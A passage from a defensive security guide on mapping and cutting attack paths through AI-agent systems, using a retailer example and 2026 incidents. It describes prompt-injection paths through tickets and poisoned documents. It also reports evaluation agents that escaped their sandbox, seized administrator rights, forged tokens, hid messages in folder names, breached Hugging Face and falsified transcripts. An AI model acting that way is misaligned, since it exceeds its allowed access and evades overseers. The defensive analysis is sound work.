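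In the other 91% of cases, only the ticket path is available. It works 10% of the time, which contributes 9.1 percentage points.

With the credential, the outsider can steer the agent through the ticket, a planted passage or a replaced model. All three fail with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 38.4%, so the outsider steers the agent 61.6% of the time and gets the records from it half as often, 30.8% of the time. The backup works 60% of the time, so at least one of the agent and the backup yields the records 72.3% of the time. This adds 6.5 percentage points to the outsider's total probability of reaching the records, which is 15.6%.

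The team can now test each fix by setting an edge's probability to zero and repeating the calculation. If the graph is too large for this, a program can estimate the answer by running many thousands of trials, each time choosing at random which edges work and checking whether the target is reachable.

| Edge removed | Number of paths it lies on | Chance that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e2 | 3 | 5.4% |
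| e1 | 1 | 6.3% |
| e3 or e4 | 3 | 10% |
| e9 | 1 | 11.9% |
| e5 or e6 | 1 | 15.1% |
| e7 or e8 | 1 | 15.4% |

Fixing the critical flaw, e3, leaves a 10% overall chance of a successful attack. Removing e1 lowers the chance further, although e1 is on only one path. A partial fix to a single component also leaves other paths open. If better training makes the agent ten times less likely to follow a hostile ticket, e1 falls from 0.2 to 0.02, but the overall chance falls only from 15.6% to 7.3%, because most of the remaining risk comes through the photo worker.

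The ranking can also change when the team considers harm. Suppose the ticket path leaks about 1,000 records before somebody notices, while the backup holds a million. The ticket path is nearly twice as likely to work, but its expected loss is 100 records, compared with 54,000 for the backup path. A team that cares mainly about the size of a leak should deal with the backup path first.

It is convenient to assume that the steps in a path succeed independently, but they often don't. When the same skill or weakness helps with several steps in a row, multiplying their average success rates makes the path look safer than it is. For example, if half of all attackers succeed at e1 40% of the time and at e2 every time, and the other half always fail at both, the averages are still 0.2 and 0.5. But the ticket path now works 20% of the time, instead of the 10% that multiplying the averages gives.

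### Finding the smallest cut

A minimum cut is the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from attacker to target. Finding one doesn't require probabilities, so it avoids most of these difficulties.

The retailer needs to cut at least one edge on the ticket path (e1 and e2) and at least one on the backup path (e3, e4 and e9), because the two paths have no edge in common.

That leaves six pairs to check, and five of them work: e1 and e3, e1 and e4, e2 and e3, e2 and e4, and e2 and e9. The sixth, e1 and e9, fails. It stops the hostile ticket and protects the backup, but the outsider can still take over the worker, plant a passage or replace the model, and get the records from the agent. The outsider's chance of success would be 2.3%. A team that fixed the two most likely paths separately could easily choose this pair.

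The same reasoning works for larger graphs. When an attacker can follow each edge without needing any other, as here, the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths that share no edges, by Menger's theorem. Standard algorithms find such a cut quickly. They can also weight each edge by how hard it is to remove and find the cut with the lowest total weight instead of the fewest edges. If some steps need several things at once, such as a write credential and a signing key, the problem becomes much harder in general, and for a large graph a team may have to accept a good cut that isn't provably the smallest.

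### Choosing between cuts of the same size

In theory, all five pairs reduce the chance to zero, so the team has to compare the kinds of edge they remove. Edges e1 and e3 are flaws. The team can train the agent to resist hostile text and repair the photo program, but somebody may find new wording or a new bug. Edges e2, e4 and e9 exist because the retailer granted some access, which it can withdraw.

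A simple test is to make each cut and then suppose that the flaws come back with their original probabilities.

| Cut | What the team removes | Chance if the flaws return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 and e3 | Two flaws | 15.6% |
| e1 and e4 | A flaw and some access | 10% |
| e2 and e3 | Some access and a flaw | 5.4% |
| e2 and e9 | Two kinds of access | 0% |
| e2 and e4 | Two kinds of access | 0% |

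The last two cuts still work even if the outsider is certain to steer the agent and run code on the worker. Without any cut, the chance of a successful attack would then be 77%.

Removing e2 and e4 is better than removing e2 and e9. With e2 and e9 removed, an intruder on the worker still gets a credential they can use to alter the refund documents and replace the model. They couldn't use it to reach the records, but they could get the agent to issue refunds. Removing e4 instead of e9 takes away the credential and all the access it gives.

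Both changes take work. To remove e4, the team would give the photo worker an identity that can only handle photos. For e2, the agent still has to look up orders, so the database should return only the logged-in customer's records. The customer's identity must come from the login, not from the model's output, or an attacker could name another customer in a ticket. Staff who use the agent to compare customers' orders would lose that feature or need a separate agent that doesn't read tickets.

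An administrator could grant the old access again by mistake. But the retailer controls that change and can log it, whereas nobody will tell the retailer when an attacker finds a new bug in the photo program.

### How repeated attempts change the numbers

The 15.6% isn't tied to a particular number of attempts by the outsider. A step that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

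Some probabilities describe chance on each attempt, such as whether a model follows the instructions in a particular ticket, while others describe the team's uncertainty about a fixed fact. If 0.1 for e3 means that the photo program has a 10% chance of containing a usable bug, uploading 100 photos doesn't change whether the bug is there. Even with models, attempts are rarely fully independent, as AgentWorm's results showed.

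The table below lets the outsider send 100 independent tickets and leaves the other edges as before.

| Fix | Chance with one ticket | Chance with 100 tickets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% | 53% |
| e1 ten times less likely | 7.3% | 47% |
| e4 removed, e1 ten times less likely | 1% | 43% |
| e2 removed | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| e2 and e4 removed | 0% | 0% |

The option in the third row is the most misleading. At 1%, it looks much safer than removing e2 alone, but an attacker who sends enough tickets gets past it almost half the time. Removing e2 closes the whole ticket path, however many tickets the attacker sends.

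Software agents make repeated attempts easy. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers' agent software works faster than people do, searches exhaustively, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run. OpenAI investigated the agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and similarly found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its test environment and join the other agents on their message board.

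A low probability of success is therefore weaker protection than it used to be, at least for steps that an attacker can repeat without getting caught. Rate limits help by reducing the number of attempts, and alarms that respond to failed attempts also help. A team that can't remove an edge should estimate how many attempts an attacker could make and use the chance that at least one succeeds as the edge's probability.

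### A published formula for the risk of a path

These calculations also leave out time. An attack may take days, and staff may stop it halfway. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a framework that includes this race in a score for each path. The analyst writes the path as a series of failures across seven layers, including sensors, data, computing and timing, and then calculates:

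risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat occurs, R is how reachable the path is, and E is how easily an attacker can exploit it. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the damage spreads. K, which measures how much the defences help, is the chance of a catastrophe within a chosen period without them, divided by the chance with them. The researchers get both chances from a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, at rates the analyst supplies.

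Some of the framework's rules are worth adopting even without its formula. Karim and colleagues count severity once, at the end of the path, so a path doesn't look worse merely because it has more steps. A control that isn't on the path doesn't change K. They also model overlapping controls together, because multiplying their separate benefits would count the same protection twice.

The framework's numbers are less convincing. Its two worked cases are a warehouse robot and a bank's loan-document agent, each over 0.75 seconds. For the robot, K is 1.527 and the chance of catastrophe with defences is 51%, which implies 77% without them. For the bank agent, defences reduce the chance from 30% to 22%. The final scores are about 2.56 million for the robot and 0.97 million for the bank agent.

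The robot's score is thus 2.65 times the bank agent's. The researchers chose the values for severity and spread, and those two values alone account for a factor of 2.64. The other terms, including the model of detection and recovery, nearly cancel out, so in these cases the ranking of the two systems comes almost entirely from what the researchers assumed about the damage.

Their simulations also produce wide ranges. The bank agent's score at the 95th percentile is 2.35 million, close to the robot's average of 2.55 million. Karim and colleagues say the values aren't calibrated and readers should only compare the scores with each other. They describe the 0.75 seconds as a short slice of the bank's process, but an attack through a loan document would more plausibly take hours or days.

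The assumptions also cause problems when a team chooses a cut. The formula treats F, R, E, S and A as independent, although a path that is easy to reach is often easy to exploit too. It scores one path at a time, so adding up the scores of paths that share edges would overstate the total, just as the retailer's four paths added up to 18.1% instead of 15.6%. If a fix closes the path completely, its risk should be zero, but the formula doesn't give that result, because the chance of catastrophe with defences is then zero and calculating K means dividing by it.

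The researchers also prove a composition theorem, which states that any valid path has a well-defined score as long as the analyst can supply a suitable value for every term. This follows almost immediately from the condition, and it doesn't show that a path with a higher score will cause larger losses. The framework is a reasonable list of things to consider about a path, but its scores would need testing against real losses before a team used them to decide which edges to remove.

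### OpenAI's repair of its package mirror

Calculations of this kind leave out undiscovered flaws. The repair of OpenAI's package mirror shows how much this can matter.

On 5 July 2026, after the mirror failed under heavy use by agents, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. That day and the next, they rebuilt the mirror, closed the routes the agents had exploited and restricted the kinds of request an agent could send. The rebuilt mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. That afternoon, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair seemed to be working. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents used a separate flaw to reach a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt mirror.

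The repair worked against the flaws it targeted. Agents tried to become administrators again on 9 July and failed, and they succeeded only on 13 July, through another flaw. But the path to the internet depended on two connections that weren't flaws: the test environments could send requests to the mirror, and the mirror could fetch files from the internet. As long as both connections remained, any new flaw in the mirror might link them into a path to the internet.

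Removing either connection would have closed this path, whatever bugs the mirror contained. OpenAI had a reason to keep them, since agents needed to install packages. It could perhaps have filled the mirror with approved packages in advance and then disconnected it from the internet, though this would have caused delays whenever somebody needed a new one. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI cut the first connection by blocking the test environments' access to the mirror.

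The staff who made the July repair were responding to the problem they had recognised, a takeover of the mirror. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand in early July what the agents' messages to one another meant. If somebody had recorded the May observation as an edge from the mirror to the internet, the team could have checked whether the repair removed that edge.

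OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal. For example, high-risk workloads will have one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI argues that attackers would have to get past all the controls simultaneously. This is a little optimistic, because an attacker who defeats one control can often keep that gain while working on the next. The benefit also depends on the controls failing independently. If they do, three controls that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once only 0.1% of the time. If all three run on one server that an attacker can take over, the figure could be close to 10%.

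### What a control in one layer can miss

Teams can also overestimate a control by crediting it with stopping attacks it never observes. Chu states this as a proposition about LASM's seven layers. Take a control whose alerts depend only on material from one layer, and an attack whose harmful content lies entirely in another. The control then raises an alert exactly as often with the attack as without it:

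P(alert, given the attack) = P(alert, given no attack)

The attack can't change how often the alert occurs, because the alert depends only on what the control reads and the attack doesn't change that. Suppose a scanner on the photo worker's container raises a false alarm on 3% of days. If an intruder alters a refund document and nothing in the container changes, the scanner will still raise an alarm on 3% of days.

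The proof is valid, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the attack changes nothing in the control's layer. The version in the main text of Chu's survey assumes only that the harmful content is confined to one layer, and infers that the other layers look unchanged. That doesn't follow for an agent. When the support agent obeys a poisoned document, the database log may show it reading 5,000 customers' records instead of one. A monitor that reads only the log could detect this.

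The formal version in Chu's appendix avoids the gap by assuming that the attack leaves every other layer statistically unchanged. Chu also says there that the theorem doesn't cover attacks that span layers, controls that read several layers, or effects that pass through an agent. Every path in the retailer's graph spans layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to any whole path. It applies at most to one stage of a path, such as the days between planting a passage and the first question that retrieves it.

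Chu's main text also claims that such a control can't block the attack, but the formal theorem covers only alerts. The difference matters when choosing cuts because restricting access can stop an attack that began in a different layer. If the retailer limits the agent to the logged-in customer's records, the database won't return anyone else's, even if nobody has detected the text that steered the agent.

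Chu concludes that attackers will choose whichever layer has no control, so every such layer is exploitable in the worst case and needs its own defence. This is a sensible precaution, but it applies only if the attacker can reach that layer and continue from there to something valuable. In the retailer's graph, an outsider can't reach the model registry once e4 is removed, even if no program inspects the models stored there. A company with a limited budget shouldn't buy one control per layer before checking which layers its attack paths cross.

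When the team estimates what a control is worth, it should change only the edges that the control can observe or block. For example, a filter on tickets may reduce e1, but it does not affect e6, where the hostile text comes from the knowledge store.

### Is good basic practice enough?

A sceptic could say that attack-path analysis distracts from ordinary security work, and the NCSC's experience partly supports that view. On 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) in response to a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Martin also reports that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real systems during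 security tests earlier in the year, they did so in most cases by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The NCSC is largely right, and the retailer's best cut supports its view. Limiting the agent to one customer's records and removing an unnecessary credential from the photo worker both apply least privilege, the old rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. Most of the weaknesses that connected the steps at Hugging Face were just as ordinary. A company should replace leaked keys and take forgotten services off the internet before it estimates any probabilities.

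But few companies have done everything on the long list of best practices. Fixing the photo program's known flaw is also best practice, but it still leaves the retailer at 10%. The graph helps the team decide which ordinary fixes to make first and check whether the ones it has finished close the path.

The NCSC's evidence is also limited to attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so it is less likely to include quiet attacks through unknown flaws. Such attacks were possible by July, when OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in one package mirror. The agent software in current use is easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

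A week later the NCSC itself published a stronger warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, although it had no planted flaw. The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Fast updates help only after a supplier knows about a flaw, while exposing less also protects against flaws that only an attacker knows about, because it removes an edge.

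The amount of analysis worth doing depends on the size of the system. A small company with one agent and a dozen accounts can probably skip the probabilities, check what the agent and each exposed program can reach, and remove any access they don't need. A company with thousands of unfixed findings can't fix them all before an attacker exploits one. It should start with the access that completes a path to something valuable, even if no scanner has scored it.

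## Testing the result, detecting movement between layers and removing an intruder

The retailer's best cut removes e2, the support agent's access to other customers' records, and e4, the photo worker's access to a cloud credential. The graph then has no path from an outsider to the customer records. But the real system may still have one if an administrator changed the setting on one worker and forgot another, so the team should test the paths before and after the change.

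### Testing one edge at a time

The safest tests use a marker, which is a harmless file or random code that the team can recognise wherever it turns up. The tester starts with whatever the attacker would have at the start of an edge, tries to get the marker across and checks whether it arrived. For e5, the tester uses the worker's credential to save a document containing a random code in the knowledge store, then deletes the document. For e9, the tester puts a dummy file in the backup folder and tries to open it with the same credential. For e2, the tester creates two invented customers, logs in as one and asks the agent for the other customer's order.

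An administrator can test the edges that follow the photo program without breaking into it, by starting a small test program inside the worker's container. The test program reports whether it can read a credential and which account the credential belongs to. It shouldn't copy the credential, because the test results would then contain a secret.

Some cloud services also offer a dry run, which checks whether an account may do something without doing it. Delinea, which sells identity security software, reports in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that the agents at Hugging Face used dry runs to learn what a machine's credentials allowed. Defenders can use dry runs to check permissions for actions they would never test for real, such as deleting a disk.

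Edges that pass through text need a different marker, preferably a call to a decoy tool that does nothing except record the call. If a test document tells the agent to call the tool, a recorded call shows that the text changed what the agent did. If the document instead tells the agent to put a code word in its reply, the word may appear only because the agent quoted the document.

### Repeating the steps that depend on a model

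A permission check normally returns the same result every time, but a model may ignore a hostile ticket once and follow it the next time. If six of 30 test tickets steer the agent, the measured rate for e1 is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 10% to 37%. With 40 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to between 15% and 26%.

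If none of the 30 tickets works, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. A weakness that works 2% of the time would produce no successes in more than half of 30-run tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 runs without a success.

These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and the test tickets resemble what an attacker would send. Suppose the 30 runs used ten wordings, three times each, and two wordings produced all six successes. The average is still 20%, but those two wordings worked every time, and an attacker who found them would use only those. The team should report results for each wording as well as the total.

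Test results also depend on the software and instructions around the model. OpenAI measured how often its agents attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the ExploitGym benchmark, and the rate could fall more than 100-fold when it used ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. A rate measured on a bare model is therefore a poor guide to how a finished product will behave. Testing only the product also doesn't show that an internal version of the same model is equally safe.

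### Running the whole chain in an isolated copy

Edges that work separately may not work in sequence. A passage that steers the agent when a tester pastes it into the input may never reach the input through the knowledge store, because the search ranks other passages higher. The team should therefore run each important path from start to finish, in a copy of the system with invented customers and fake credentials.

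The team should record where each failed run stopped. If the chain succeeds in four of 50 runs and 40 of the failed runs stop at the search, a small change to the search settings could make the path far more likely to work. The team should also list every difference between the copy and the real system, including the model version and the agent's tools.

The copy's isolation needs its own test. A copy isn't isolated if it shares a cache, a login service or a package mirror like OpenAI's with production. Before the first run, a tester can try to send a marker from the copy to the internet and to production, both directly and through each service the copy uses.

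OpenAI recommends using AI agents to repeat such tests continuously, since a change that looks unrelated to security can reopen a path. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* also argues that defenders should point AI at their own systems and let it follow the attack chain. Both recommendations are sensible, but several of the 2026 intrusions began as tests of AI agents. Agents that look for attack paths should therefore run in the copy, with a time limit and a person who can stop them.

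### What a failed test shows

A failed test attack shows only that one attempt by one method didn't work. At Hugging Face, the agents first tried to make the dataset loader fetch the machine's cloud credentials from a web address. Delinea reports that the loader's list of permitted addresses blocked all these attempts. The agents then had the loader read local files, which the list didn't cover. A tester who had tried only web addresses would have recorded the loader as safe.

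The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror were weak evidence for a similar reason. They returned HTTP error 400, which generally indicates a badly formed request, so a better-formed request to the same address might have succeeded.

The reason an attack failed in testing therefore matters. If the order database refuses the request because the account lacks permission, the refusal should hold whatever the ticket says. If the model merely ignored the ticket, another wording may work. A timeout may only mean there was a mistake in the test setup. To rule that out, the tester should include a request that ought to succeed. For example, after the retailer removes e2, a test customer should still be able to see their own order through the agent, but not anyone else's.

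The team should then test all four paths again, including the ones it thinks the cut has closed, and start some runs from components it assumes an attacker already controls. With e2 gone, the agent shouldn't be able to retrieve another customer's record, even if a passage is planted directly in the knowledge store.

### Logs that connect the layers

The team can use the same markers to test detection. After each run, it can search its logs for the marker and see which steps left a record.

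| Layer | What to log | Details that connect it to other layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Programs started on each machine; requests to Kubernetes and the cloud provider | Which credential, issued to which program, used from which address |
| Data | Reads and writes in document stores, memory and training data | The item's ID and version, and who wrote it |
| Model | Each call to the model | The model file's digest and the ID of every item in the input |
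| Agent goal | The task, the person who asked for it and each tool call | The request ID, the login and what the agent asked the tool to do |

To connect these records, the software around the model can create a request ID when a ticket arrives and attach it to every resulting search, model call, tool call and database query. The model shouldn't supply the ID, because hostile text could get it to supply a different one. When a program obtains an access token for the request, it should log the token's ID beside the request ID. If somebody later uses a copy of the token from another address, investigators can trace it to the original request.

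Because a request ID can't connect a document that somebody altered in March to an answer the agent gives in July, the search program has to record which version of each document it supplied, and the store has to record who wrote that version.

Grouping events by request ID can also separate those that belong to the same attack. OpenAI's agents found credentials in one run and used them in others, so each run contained only part of the attack. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends comparing activity across runs, because shared credentials and repeated probing may look suspicious only when runs are viewed together. Analysts therefore need to be able to search by credential and by document as well as by request.

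### Four events that look normal alone

Suppose the retailer hasn't yet made its cut, and the photo worker's account can write to the knowledge store because it saves photo captions there. An intruder on the worker uses the account to alter a refund document.

| Time | Event | Why nobody would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March, 02:14 | The photo worker's account saves version 7 of document D118 | It saves captions to the same store every night |
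| 9 March, 10:31:04 | The agent retrieves D118, version 7, for request R77 | It reads refund documents all day |
| 9 March, 10:31:09 | The agent calls the order lookup tool for request R77 | Most tickets need an order lookup |
| 9 March, 10:31:10 | The database returns customer 8841's record to the agent's account | The credential is valid and may read every record |

The request ID connects the last three events, and the document version connects them to the first. The login for R77 belongs to customer 2093, not 8841. Together, the events show that a photo program rewrote a refund document and that the agent opened another customer's record seconds after reading the document.

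Combining events also reduces false alarms. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 tickets a day. In 1% of them it reads a recently changed document, and in 0.5% it opens another customer's record for a legitimate reason, such as a gift order. Separate alarms for each event would go off 30 times a day in total. If the two events are unrelated, an alarm that requires both on the same ticket would go off about once every ten days, which a person has time to check.

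Rules like this catch only sequences that somebody has anticipated. Elastic, a company that sells monitoring software, says attackers can evade sequence rules more easily than alarms on a single telling outcome, such as a dataset worker starting a command line. It recommends combining records of credential access on a machine with the Kubernetes and cloud logs that show where somebody used the credential. Elastic wrote its advice after Hugging Face published the attack and demonstrated part of it on mock data, so the advice isn't evidence that the rules would have caught the intrusion in time.

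Some alarms work without combining signals. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which might include a fake credential that no legitimate program has reason to use. Refused requests are useful for the same reason. Delinea counts 84 refused operations against the stores that held Hugging Face's credentials and keys. Once the retailer has removed e2, attempts to open a stranger's record will also be refused, and a run of these refusals from the support agent should alert somebody.

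### The alerts that people missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the package mirror, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

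The detection on 27 June worked, and the investigation found the right cause two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The benchmark didn't require a message board shared by agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, though the decision may have seemed reasonable to people who expect a hacking benchmark to produce network scans. The leaders who handled the mirror's failure a week later didn't see the significance of what the investigation had found.

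The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the evaluation runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the company's stored secrets and created another administrator account. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face only the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

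Jake Williams, an expert IANS quotes, says OpenAI was negligent because it knew its agents were exploiting the mirror but didn't add monitoring to catch the next attempt. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, responders would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, because they had confirmed the activity was real.

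OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises. More alerts wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when people saw an alert and let the run continue.

At Hugging Face, the failure was in passing the alert from the software to the on-call staff. Delinea quotes the company as saying that its AI-based tools combined the warning signals, then "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team". noze's summary says instead that several systems produced signals but nothing combined them. Delinea's version is more likely, because TechTrenches interprets the timeline the same way in *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, and Hugging Face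 had already credited the combined signals with revealing the compromise. The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

A team can test this part without an attack by triggering an unannounced marker alert on a weekend and timing how long someone with the authority to stop an agent takes to respond.

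### Reconstructing the intrusion at Hugging Face

While cutting the agents off, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the outside application the agents had used as a base. Schneier reproduces the company's account of how it matched those logs with records from its own platform. There were too many events to read by hand, so staff used AI models to help.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

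Much of the traffic was unreadable at first because the agents had split it into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered by reproducing the agents' method. iTnews reports in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* that the agents had made this easier by leaving encryption keys behind. A more careful attacker might not leave them, so an investigator who searches stolen traffic and finds few credentials shouldn't conclude that few were taken.

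An agent's own record also needs checking against logs it couldn't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its monitors use.

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A small company may not have the hardware to run a large model, but it can find out in advance whether its usual provider will process attack logs, and arrange an alternative if not.

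### Removing an intruder in order

The order of the clean-up matters because an intruder can undo a step that comes too early. If the retailer gives a compromised worker a new credential, the intruder can read that one too.

The team should first stop the agents, their scheduled jobs and any other copies, and preserve their logs and memory as evidence as it does so. This can take longer than expected. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the model family involved, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

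Next, the team revokes every identity the intruder could have used. It starts with signing keys, because anyone who holds one can keep issuing new tokens while staff cancel the old ones. The team also has to look for accounts the intruder created, since replacing existing passwords doesn't affect them. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made. After each change, someone should try the old credential to confirm that the service refuses it. This check would have shown Cline that it had deleted the wrong token.

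Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters that the agents never entered. Delinea argues that this was necessary because Hugging Face had shared long-lived credentials between systems and so couldn't prove which systems they had worked on. Delinea sells an alternative to such credentials, but its reasoning is sound. Using separate, short-lived credentials for each system reduces both the scale of an attack and the clean-up afterwards.

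The team then rebuilds the machines from known-good images and gives new credentials only to the rebuilt machines. Hugging Face wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. The team also needs to check the images against digests recorded before the intrusion, because a tampered cache could put the intruder's program back on a clean machine.

The team's last step is to check the agent memory, retrieval stores, training data and models that the intruder may have written to. For each identity the intruder could have used, the team lists every change made during the exposure and compares each changed item with an earlier version. The exposure starts at the earliest possible access, not at the first alert. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the mirror a month before the alert on 27 June. Until the check is complete, the team should keep its own agents off or run them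 from copies that predate the exposure.

A model can carry a learned habit through a rebuild even if nobody tampered with its files. OpenAI rebuilt its mirror on 6 July, which removed the old messages, but some of its research agents ran on a model trained while the old message board was available. On 8 July, those agents built a new board by putting their messages in folder names. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication, which probably made the agents more likely to try it again.

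### The signing key left in OpenAI's cache

On 13 July, agents stole the key that signs the mirror's administrator tokens. They then left files in a part of the mirror's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The files included the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found the files, decrypted the key and forged a new administrator token, which the mirror accepted.

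Fixing the flaw or hunting for malicious software wouldn't have stopped these agents, because they didn't need a new flaw or a hidden program on the server. OpenAI had to replace the key, because agents had also sent it to an outside site and deleting the files from the cache wouldn't have been enough.

It hadn't done so because it hadn't yet noticed the theft. The clean-up of 5 and 6 July came a week too early to deal with this key, so the case is partly a failure of detection. It still shows the danger of a forgotten key, because six days after the theft, agents that hadn't carried it out regained administrator rights using only what others had left behind. OpenAI's report doesn't clearly separate what these agents did with those rights from what other agents did that day, so the full damage from the key is uncertain.

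### A checklist for judging someone else's analysis

A reviewer should ask for records rather than assurances, and should pick the examples instead of accepting the ones the team has prepared.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- |
| The map covers the real system | The cloud provider's list of accounts, matched to the inventory, with an explanation for any left over |
| The targets include what outsiders want | The written list of targets, and the harm expected if an attacker reads or changes each one |
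| An edge exists | A dated test record showing the identity used, the marker and where it arrived |
| A missing edge is really absent | The setting that blocks it, and a refused test beside a similar one that succeeded |
| Success rates for model steps are sound | The number of runs, the results for each wording, the model version and the confidence interval |
| The test copy resembles production | A list of differences, including the agent's instructions, tools and permissions |
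| The test copy is isolated | Failed attempts to get a marker out through every shared service |
| A fix closes the path | Repeat tests of every path to the target, some starting from components assumed to be compromised |
| Logs connect across layers | A live trace of one past ticket, chosen by the reviewer, from document to model call, tool call and credential |
| Alerts reach somebody who can act | The result of the last unannounced test, with the response time and the name of the person who could stop the agent |
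| Investigators can analyse an attack | A trial in which their chosen model processed realistic attack logs |
| Old access no longer works | Refused attempts with the old credentials, and with a token signed by the old key |
| The clean-up covered what the intruder wrote | The evidence for the start of the exposure, and a list of every document, memory entry, dataset and model changed after it |
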